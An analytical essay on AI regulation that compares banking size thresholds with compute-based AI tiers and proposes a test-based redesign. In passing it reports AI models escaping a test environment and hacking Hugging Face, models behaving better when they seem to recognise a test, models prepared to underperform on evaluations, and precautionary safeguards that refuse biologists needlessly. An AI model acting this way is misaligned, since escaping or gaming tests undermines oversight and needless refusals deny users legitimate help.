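Tests built by governments are also becoming too easy for new models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, both models broke into the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Their safeguards were switched off, and a set-up error gave them some extra starting access. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. The test therefore went from too hard to too easy within one generation of models, and it could not measure the difference between two models that both failed or both succeeded.

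Benchmark scores near the maximum can hide large differences between models. Epoch AI explains that people underestimated Claude Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in developing exploits partly because scores on many of the benchmarks they used were close to the maximum.

Researchers may be able to learn more from old tests by examining how a model solved each task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated saturation by keeping only the questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. The researchers had an AI judge compare pairs of correct solutions, and used its verdicts to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the answers, did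 not do significantly better than that assumption.

This method would take little extra compute, but it might be more intrusive. Hiding the model's reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science, so a developer that normally keeps that reasoning secret would have to hand it over. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. A regulator could use the method to compare similar models but shouldn't rely on it to rule out an unexpected jump in capability.

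According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), good results on written or simulated tests of biological risk may not predict success in a laboratory, and a model can solve some genetic-sequence tests using simple statistics such as sequence length. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the best models score about 52% on a virology test where experts score about 22%. The test has plenty of room to measure further improvement, but outscoring experts on it doesn't show that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work.

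When a model succeeds at every test of dangerous capabilities, a regulator already has reason to treat it as dangerous, so a harder test may change little. Extra testing is then most useful for checking whether the safeguards work.

### The duties in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice turns much of this into commitments. Signing is voluntary, but it is the standard way to show compliance with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the part on dangerous models, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that developers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

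Developers commit to running "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points themselves, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. Depending on the results, incidents and what they learn after release, they must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

The Code is stricter than the stepwise procedure in one respect. A developer must complete a full assessment before release, even if every light test looked fine. For this it must use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Samwald and colleagues also set out what rigorous evaluation involves:

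- Testers must make at least as much effort to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would.
- They need enough time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- They must test the safeguards under attack, in more depth if the decision to release depends on them.
- Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well as the developer's own staff.

The Code exempts a "similarly safe or safer" model from outside evaluation. The developer compares its new model with a reference model that has completed the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on light benchmarks, and there must be no other reason to think it riskier. This avoids repeated testing of minor variants, but the comparison is unreliable when benchmarks are saturated, because two models with perfect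 scores meet the benchmark condition even if one is far more capable. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude the worst cases, provided that the AI Office treats a saturated benchmark as out of date.

Meta used a similar comparison in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). On chemical and biological tests, its model performed no better than comparable open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That is good evidence that releasing the model added little danger, but it doesn't show how dangerous the existing models were.

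The most intrusive form of evaluation is still under discussion. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluation. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. They could learn what benchmark scores don't show, such as how the developer trained the model and what went wrong in internal use. This access would also put more trade secrets at risk, so under the necessity step the Office would have to explain why ordinary outside testing isn't enough.

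### Should a small developer test less?

Mougan and colleagues think the burden of an evaluation should be judged in light of the developer's size and capacity, how the developer releases the model, and how far its constraints are self-imposed. For example, a company that schedules a release two weeks after training has weak grounds to complain about a four-week test.

The case for relief rests on Bradford's argument about fixed costs. The large simulation in the table would cost a start-up with €10 million in revenue 15% of a year's sales, but a firm with €10 billion only 0.015%. If the start-up can't pay, it won't release its model. The public then loses whatever good the model would have done, and the largest firms face less competition.

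The objection is that a small team's model can be just as dangerous as a large firm's. If so, testing it prevents just as much harm.

I find the objection convincing for some risks but not all. Samwald and colleagues distinguish risks that grow with a model's reach from risks that grow with its capabilities, and note that a few people can sometimes cause disproportionate harm. A small developer with few users is less likely to distort an election, so lighter testing for mass manipulation makes sense. But one user may be enough to cause serious harm with a biological weapon. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't withdraw it after discovering a problem, so small developers that publish their models may need more testing than large ones that don't.

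Revenue and staff numbers are also poor measures of what a developer can afford. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new company's first open-weight model, which took about 10,500 advanced chips four weeks to train in one stage alone. The company tested the model for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, tested it too. A single example doesn't show that every newcomer can do this, but a company that can pay for so much training can usually pay for testing. Training costs would therefore be a better basis for relief than revenue.

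The Code mainly eases paperwork and organisational requirements for smaller companies. Small and mid-sized signatories can write less detailed reports and make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee. They can ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators, but the Code doesn't let them test less thoroughly. EU rules for small banks similarly simplify reporting while leaving most capital requirements in place.

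Public testing could go further, because it reduces the burden on a small developer without reducing the information the testing provides. The UK's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy once and can use it on many models. The AI Office could offer the same service to small developers, though the Code says only that it "may" provide support.

The tier itself may be part of the problem. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If that happens, the Commission would do better to move small developers with unremarkable models out of the tier than to weaken the tests for everyone in it.

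### How precaution limits stopping early

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before the scientific evidence is complete. The principle is binding in EU law, and it is in tension with proportionality when a test result is unclear. A developer can argue that more testing would be excessive because nobody has shown its model to be dangerous, and a regulator can reply that nobody has shown it to be safe.

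Mougan and colleagues reconcile the two by giving considerable weight to testing until evaluators are adequately confident. Suppose a regulator would accept a 1% probability that a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, after the model failed a cheap test, that probability was 0.4% if dangerous models rarely fail the test, but 6% if they fail it 30% of the time. A regulator that can't tell which assumption is right should plan for 6% and require another test, even if it thinks 0.4% is more likely.

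The Code applies the same idea through a safety margin. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for the possibility that tests missed some abilities, that the model will improve after testing, and that people will get round the safeguards. Uncertainty alone can therefore raise a risk estimate. Anthropic recently raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

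A developer can take precautions without more testing by assuming the worst and adding safeguards. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds when its tests couldn't rule that out. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro although it rated both below its critical level. Stopping tests early is much less dangerous when the developer accepts the heavier duties. But if the model turns out to be harmless, biologists may face refusals needlessly.

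Precaution can't justify endless testing either, since no test gives certainty. At some point, spending another €1 million on tests would change nobody's decision, and further testing would then be disproportionate. Mougan and colleagues don't say how much confidence is adequate. Under the Code, developers define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the company that pays for the next test also helps decide whether it is needed. The AI Office can question that decision. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal questions to developers three weeks later, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

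## Which banking lessons carry over to AI tiers

Bank thresholds have missed dangerous banks, led others to stop growing just below the cutoff, and rewarded banks for managing the number being measured. Any law that attaches duties to a number can cause the same problems, so AI laws probably will too. But the evidence on AI is much thinner, and AI models are dangerous for different reasons than banks are. Some banking remedies therefore fit AI badly. Indexing, for example, can move an AI threshold in the wrong direction.

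### Whether training compute still tracks capability

SVB's regulatory category didn't reflect its main weakness, a reliance on uninsured deposits, because no indicator measured them. Similarly, a tier based on training compute will miss any danger that compute doesn't reflect.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called compute the most suitable measure then available for finding general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. But the paper also called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should help decide which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that a compute threshold should not decide whether a developer may go ahead with a risky activity, because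 compute is an even less direct proxy for risk than capability, which is already imperfect. Sceptics at the time thought that regulators and companies had accepted the link between scale and harm too readily.

The argument can be put in a simple formula:

effective compute = A × x,

where x is the number of operations used in training and A is how much capability a developer gets from each one. Ranking models by x works well as long as A is similar for all developers and changes slowly.

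On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, published evidence that A has changed a great deal. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

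In backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26. According to the same discussion, the figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic didn't get below the threshold by leaving them out.

Those later stages are one reason A has risen. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code and receives feedback on its results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. The table shows OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Both sets of figures come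 from 机器之心's account.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

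Training compute is also a weaker proxy for the ability of reasoning models, because part of that ability comes from compute used each time the model runs. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks when it uses one unit of compute on each, and 60% when it uses 30 units. A customer with a large budget then has a more dangerous tool than a customer with a small budget, but a tier based on training compute would be the same for both.

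Distillation causes a different problem, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and so give it some of the large one's abilities. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 5 × 10^24. Whether the small model belongs in the top tier depends on whether the law counts the compute used to train the large one. If the two models belong to different companies, the small model's developer may not know how much compute that was. It is hard to tell from public evidence how much distillation has weakened the link between compute and capability in practice, because developers rarely disclose how they trained their models.

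Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that laws were assuming better models would come from more pretraining, while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but progress in pretraining later sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Caputo's warning about the laws is still right, though, because much of the recent progress came from better methods, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

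The gap already mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and State Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a mistake. McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold for the gap, but he also said that Anthropic can't know other developers' training figures, so his explanation must rest on what others have disclosed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law before making that request.

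### Size harms in one case and only hints in the other

The comparison with banks fails because the indicator measures different things in the two fields. A bank's size is part of the harm its failure causes. If a bank with $2 trillion in assets collapses, other firms lose access to $2 trillion of loans, deposits and trades, however well or badly its managers ran it. The G-SIB score is therefore useful even though it deliberately ignores how likely a failure is.

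A model's training compute is only evidence of what the model can do, and harm also depends on who has access and which safeguards work. Banks of the same size pose roughly similar dangers if they fail, but models trained with the same number of operations can differ as much as GPT-4o and its successors do, or as much as a weather model and a model that can write malicious software.

A bank regulator can sort banks into useful tiers by total assets alone, with some mistakes near the boundaries, and extra indicators refine the result. Tiers based on compute need test results to work at all, because compute alone may rank AI models in the wrong order.

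The number of users is a closer match for a bank's assets, so the banking model works fairly well for harms that grow with the number of users, but poorly for harms that one capable user can cause.

### How many models and developers are near the lines

Banking research predicts that some developers will stay just below a threshold if crossing it costs more than it brings in, and that this will be more common when the indicator is easy to adjust. Developers can adjust training compute quite easily by stopping a run early.

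Suppose training costs $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, and models above 10^26 FLOP face extra duties that cost $10 million to meet. A start-up that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could stop just below the threshold. It would save $5 million on compute and $10 million on duties, and give up less than 5% of the planned training compute. If algorithmic efficiency (A) triples every year, better methods would make up for that loss in about 16 days.

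California's heaviest duties apply to a whole company once it has enough revenue and has trained one model above the threshold. A second such model adds only a release report, so a large developer that has already crossed the threshold has little reason to keep later models below it. Any bunching just below the threshold should therefore appear among small and new developers.

Nobody can check this yet. The most useful evidence about the future is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from 2025 that starts from the world's stock of AI chips. It estimates how much of that stock developers will use for training and divides the total among models of different sizes, following patterns from 2017 to 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives these 90% intervals for the end of 2028:

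| Threshold | Models above it |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's line) | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's and New York's line) | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows faster each year. The forecast is probably too low, because its database covers only notable models. But it also assumes that developers keep dividing their compute as they did before 2023. If they increasingly get better models from the same amount of compute, as Anthropic says it does, fewer models might pass 10^26 than forecast. Models just below the threshold would then be more capable than legislators expected when they chose it.

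Even the upper figures are small for a bunching study. Researchers studying bank thresholds had hundreds of quarterly observations and still left out the $700 billion line, because only six banks were near it. Suppose 20 models had used between half and twice the threshold compute. If developers ignored the line and models were equally likely to be on either side, 14 or more would be below it by chance about 6% of the time, so at least 15 would have to be below it for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

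Models from one company aren't independent either. If six developers had trained those 20 models, the evidence would be closer to six observations, and all six developers would have to be below the line. Banks also file their total assets every quarter, while AI developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. Outside estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, enough to put a model on the wrong side of the line.

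Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below a threshold that triggers duties, and improved methods are a simpler explanation for this than bunching. Many of the models were well below the threshold, whereas a company trying to avoid one usually stays close to it. Since June, Anthropic has also asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most others.

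The comparison also fails when firms stay just below a threshold over time. A bank that pauses at $10 billion is still a $10 billion bank a year later, but a developer that keeps training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP can release a much stronger model each time. If A in the formula above triples every year, a model just below the line next year will have three times the effective compute of one just below it today. Bunching does some economic harm in banking but limits the size of the banks that bunch, whereas in AI it need not limit capability.

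### Arbitrage, with and without intent

Banks have lowered their regulatory burden by restructuring, relabelling, and shrinking the indicator regulators use on the date it is measured. AI developers could do similar things. A group could train models in one company and sell them through another, or two companies could each do half of the training. A vendor could describe a hiring tool as performing a "narrow procedural task" to stay out of the EU's high-risk tier.

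Neither practice has left much public evidence so far. The EU's high-risk duties haven't started to apply, so a vendor gains little yet from classifying its product as harmless, and California's law has been in force for less than a year. The California law closes the simplest way around its revenue threshold by counting affiliates' revenue. The banking record suggests that companies will try other ways around the rules once the duties cost money. It also suggests checking self-classification early, because banks' "liquidity guarantees" looked acceptable until the market froze.

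Developers can't window-dress training compute by shrinking it for a reporting date, as banks can with their balance sheets, because the total only goes up. This rules out the form of arbitrage that bank researchers know best, but it also rules out their best method of detection, because a model's training happens once and there is no rebound to observe.

Tiers based on compute also create a problem that banks don't really have. A developer that finds a more efficient training method lowers its regulatory burden without lowering the risk. It would have looked for the method anyway to save money, so rules against deliberate avoidance don't cover this case. Ordinary progress will therefore move dangerous models out of the tier.

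### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a yardstick that improves when training methods do. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it carries the same information as pretraining loss:

loss = −average of ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^loss,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If the model gives the right piece a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If it gives the right piece one half, its perplexity is 2.

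In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI abilities come from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of text, so developers should track that predictor's quality. He proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and that no developer cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although they help the company's competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

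Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put the idea more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

These limits would be more drastic than tiers, because a developer that crosses into a higher tier faces more requirements, whereas one that reaches a limit has to stop. A poor indicator would therefore do more damage, whether by stopping safe development or by letting dangerous development continue, which is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* rejected compute for this purpose in 2024.

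Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki's openness, published Anthropic's own losses and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137 in the table of OpenAI models, but let through o3, which scored 149. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the same example.

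The second drawback is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Some ordinary training choices have this effect, so a developer near a limit would have a reason to prefer them. To lower its score on a broad test of the finished model, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. The indicators in a G-SIB's score differ in the same way, since a bank can trim its derivatives more cheaply than it can cut a full year of payments.

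Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in one can teach a model bad behaviour. In its automated audits of the four Claude models that went through similar later training, the larger models misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He called this evidence preliminary. One reason for caution is that Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often showed signs of knowing it was in a test, and it may have behaved better for that reason.

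The first two objections are strong. The third rests on four models from one company, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan acknowledges a real argument against it. Models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Kaplan's reply also goes further than Pachocki's proposal requires, since Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity *and other measurements*. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. So the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

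A common limit on loss would also be hard to apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that losses depend on how a developer divides text into pieces and on what data it uses. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and its latest models are below 0.8, while Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2. These numbers are not on the same scale, so they don't show which company is ahead. A common limit would require a shared set of test text, kept secret so that developers could not train on it.

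The table compares the yardsticks by the qualities that mattered for banks.

| Yardstick | When it is known | What it misses | Cost of making it look low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods, compute at the time of use | Small, and falling as methods improve |
| Pretraining loss | After the first stage | Reinforcement learning | Almost none |
| Tests of the finished model | After training | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out | A worse product, or a lie |
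| The developer's yearly compute spending | Continuously | Dangerous models that are cheap to make | Less research, or moving it to a partner |

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The third and fourth yardsticks come late or take more resources to check, so a regulator needs to know how much a mistake matters. When a bank fails, the state can protect depositors, sell the bank or lend to other troubled banks. These steps are expensive and leave some harm, but they can repair much of it. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, nobody can reverse the deaths.

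This changes how cautious a threshold should be. In the earlier example of a biological-weapons test, the duty was worth its cost if p × d × H > C, where p was the probability of danger. Now let u be the share of the harm that nobody can put right afterwards, and count only that share:

p × d × u × H > C.

Suppose a duty costs $10 million and has an even chance of preventing a $10 billion harm. If nine-tenths of the harm can be repaired, u is 0.1 and the duty is worthwhile when p, the probability of danger, is above 2%. If none of it can be repaired, the threshold falls to 0.2%. An AI regulator facing irreparable harm should therefore apply the duty at a tenth of the probability, and accept that the tier will include many more harmless models.

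This reasoning doesn't apply to every AI tier. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, and a court can award compensation, though not always in time. For hiring tools, u may be no higher than for banks. The case for covering many models is strongest where the harm is large and permanent, and it justifies cheap duties more easily than costly ones.

### Capability moves in months, and regulators see little of it

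SVB tripled in size in two years, too fast for the rules to keep up. AI can advance faster. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 169.9 on the company's capability index in June 2026, and its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 later that year. An unreleased model from November scored 186.3, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2. That gain was larger than the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

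A regulator would miss most of this if it measured a model only once a year or looked only at released models. Duties that begin at release don't cover an unreleased model that a company's own research teams already use.

Bank supervisors receive standard figures every quarter and can send examiners into a bank. AI regulators have no comparable flow of information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the public can't see what happens inside these labs. The company proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute.

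Even outside experts with special access can publish only part of what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up competitors. That may justify keeping the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator with a duty of secrecy. Banks routinely give their supervisors confidential figures.

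California has started to fill the gap with SB 53. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out the law, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, but gives public bodies power to check their claims. The report presents this as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules and acting late may leave society exposed. Checking the claims depends on staff who understand the evidence, and SVB's failure showed that having the evidence is not enough.

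### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Bank supervisors regulate the bank rather than each loan. An AI law could likewise place its duties on the developer, for example on every company that spends more than a certain amount a year on compute for AI research.

Much of the danger comes from the company's activity as a whole. The Hugging Face hack came out of a company's own testing, and the strongest models are often not for sale. A company also handles security against theft, whistleblower protection and incident reporting once for all its models, so tiers assigned model by model fit these duties awkwardly.

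Total spending would also be a harder indicator to escape. Kaplan expects single training runs to become a poor measure of capability, but he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. A company that stays at the frontier with small training runs would still be identifiable by its total spending. Under SB 53 as it stands, a company with billions in revenue and the best model in the world wouldn't count as a frontier developer if it had never used more than 10^26 FLOP on a model.

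Companies would also cross a threshold less often if it applied to the whole company instead of to each model. A company that trains ten models a year would face the threshold once, instead of having to decide ten times how long to train.

The drawback is that spending measures ambition better than danger. A company could spend heavily on compute for weather forecasts or film effects without building anything dangerous. More seriously, a small group could fine-tune a published model into something harmful on a tiny budget, and a law that covered only large spenders would not apply to that group. Duties on a developer also become much less effective once it has published a model, because others can then change it.

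Entity rules therefore suit information, security and governance, but testing still has to be done on particular models. Regulators can combine the two, as bank supervisors do when they oversee a whole bank and also inspect its riskiest loans.

### Testing the banking remedies on an invented tier

Suppose a country has a law with a single threshold. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 FLOP must meet four duties, which cost $10 million a year for each model:

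- registration and quarterly reports, $0.2 million
- short screening tests, $0.3 million
- a full evaluation with outside testers, $3.5 million
- safeguards against misuse and security against theft, $6 million.

A developer below the threshold has no obligations. Any of the remedies that bank regulators use or propose could change this design, but not all of them suit AI tiers.

The idea of narrower bands carries over only in part. Regulators can't divide safeguards into small steps as they can capital, and a finer scale would only attach more precise burdens to a number that ranks models badly. It would still be useful to separate the duties so that the less burdensome ones begin earlier.

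Averaging a measure over time, as some banking rules do, suits a developer's spending, which can rise and fall, but not training compute, which is a running total. Measuring spending over a full year would keep a company from reaching a lower tier by pausing its research before a reporting date.

Using several indicators is the banking lesson that carries over best to AI tiers, because each indicator misses something that another measures. If a developer had to exceed every threshold to enter the higher tier, as it must exceed both compute and revenue thresholds for California's heavier duties, each added indicator would give it another way to stay out. The euro area takes a more cautious approach, in which meeting any one criterion is enough to put a bank in the higher tier.

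**Indexing.** Bank thresholds rise with the economy because a bank of a given size matters less in a larger economy. For a model, the right direction depends on what the tier is for. Suppose the aim is to catch every model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. That takes a fixed amount of effective compute, E, so the threshold should be

x = E / A,

which *falls* as methods improve. If A triples every year, a line at 10^26 should drop to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If the aim is instead to watch the few most advanced models, the line should rise with the frontier.

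The difference helps explain why some people want higher thresholds and others want lower ones. Experts and governments in the EU have urged the Commission to raise its threshold from 10^25, and Anthropic has urged American legislators to lower theirs to 10^25. The EU defines its tier by reference to the most advanced models, while Anthropic is worried about capable models that the law misses. The same model can also become less dangerous as defences improve, for example when software makers fix the flaws it could exploit. A formula that raises or lowers the threshold automatically is therefore risky, and a yearly review by people who can see test results fits better.

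APRA's plan to give a bank 12 months to comply after it moves up a tier would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic went through several generations of models between June and November 2026. But developers know their training plans in advance, so the notice period can come before the move up a tier. The law can require developers to register before training and have safeguards ready before anyone uses the model.

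An official could designate a dangerous model for a higher tier whatever its compute. This power matters more for AI than for banks because the automatic indicators for AI are worse. It works only if the official hears about the model, which is the main reason to make reporting easy and broad. Evaluators with long-term access inside companies could also supply this information, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept such evaluators. The developer would still be entitled to a hearing and to the reasons for the decision.

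**Simple, conservative rules for small firms.** A small American bank can skip risk-weighted capital calculations if it holds more capital. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be to skip the full evaluation and adopt safeguards as if the model were dangerous, which would cost $6.5 million instead of $10 million. This substitution works less well than in banking because capital absorbs losses from any cause, while safeguards stop only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought of.

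### The burden before and after

The redesigned tier has one threshold for the developer and then lets test results decide the rest.

| Duty | Cost a year | Trigger before | Trigger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and reports | $0.2 million | Model of 10^26 FLOP | Group spends $50 million a year on compute for AI research, or plans a model of 10^25 FLOP |
| Screening tests | $0.3 million | The same | Every general-purpose model above 10^24 FLOP from a registered developer, before internal use |
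| Full evaluation | $3.5 million | The same | Screening can't rule out danger, or an official designates the model |
| Safeguards and security | $6 million | The same | The evaluation can't rule out danger, or the developer skips it |

An outside body would run the screening so that developers don't classify themselves. The tests would vary by model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* suggests that when nobody has yet estimated a model's risk, early signs can guide the choice of tests. These include the model's training data and methods, the likely number of users and whether the developer will publish the model. A model trained on a lot of virology would get more biological tests, and one that anyone will be able to download would get closer scrutiny overall.

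Registered developers would also report their pretraining loss confidentially. No duty would depend on it directly, so they would have little reason to distort it. If the loss fell suddenly, the regulator would know to look at the next model early.

The next table applies both versions to invented cases. Juniper, the start-up with an outdated model, and Basalt, the industrial group with a small but dangerous one, come from the comparison of AI laws. The table adds the assumption that Basalt's experiments brought its yearly compute bill to $60 million, though its final training run was cheap.

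| Developer and model | Compute (FLOP) | Danger | Burden before | Burden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 2 × 10^26 | Low | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Juniper, if it had stopped early | 9.9 × 10^25 | Low | Nothing | $0.5 million |
| Basalt | 6 × 10^24 | High | Nothing | $10 million |
| A leading laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | High | $10 million | $10 million |
| A university group that spends $8 million | 5 × 10^24 | Unknown | Nothing | Nothing |

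Under the old schedule, B(x) jumps from zero to $10 million at 10^26 FLOP. Under the new one, compute alone never adds more than $0.5 million, so Juniper gains nothing by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25. The other $9.5 million depends on the test results.

That moves the cliff without removing it. A model that narrowly fails the screening can cost its developer $9.5 million more than one that narrowly passes, so developers will want their models to look harmless. They will find this harder than trimming a training run, for the reason Kaplan gives, but a developer could still prepare a model to do badly on particular tests. A model might also do badly without such preparation if it recognises that it is being tested. The regulator would need to change the tests often and recheck some of the models that passed.

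If the forecast for the end of 2028 is right and every model stays in use, the old law would cover 45 to 148 models and cost between $450 million and $1.5 billion a year. The new one would cover the 103 to 306 models above 10^25, more than twice as many, and its cost would depend on how many turned out to be dangerous. If a fifth of them needed all four duties, it would cost about $250 million to $730 million a year, roughly half as much as the old law, plus a little for screening smaller models.

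The saving disappears if somewhat more than 40% of the models need every duty. That could easily happen, because the progress that makes small models dangerous will make larger ones dangerous first. The higher cost would then result from findings that the models are dangerous, which justify a heavy burden better than a count of operations does.

The redesign still misses the university group, which spends too little to register and whose model is too small to trigger any requirements. Lowering the spending threshold to $5 million would catch the group but also bring in hundreds of laboratories and small companies, most of them harmless. An official could designate the model after a tip from a researcher or customer, but if the group had already published it, the designation would come too late to get it back.
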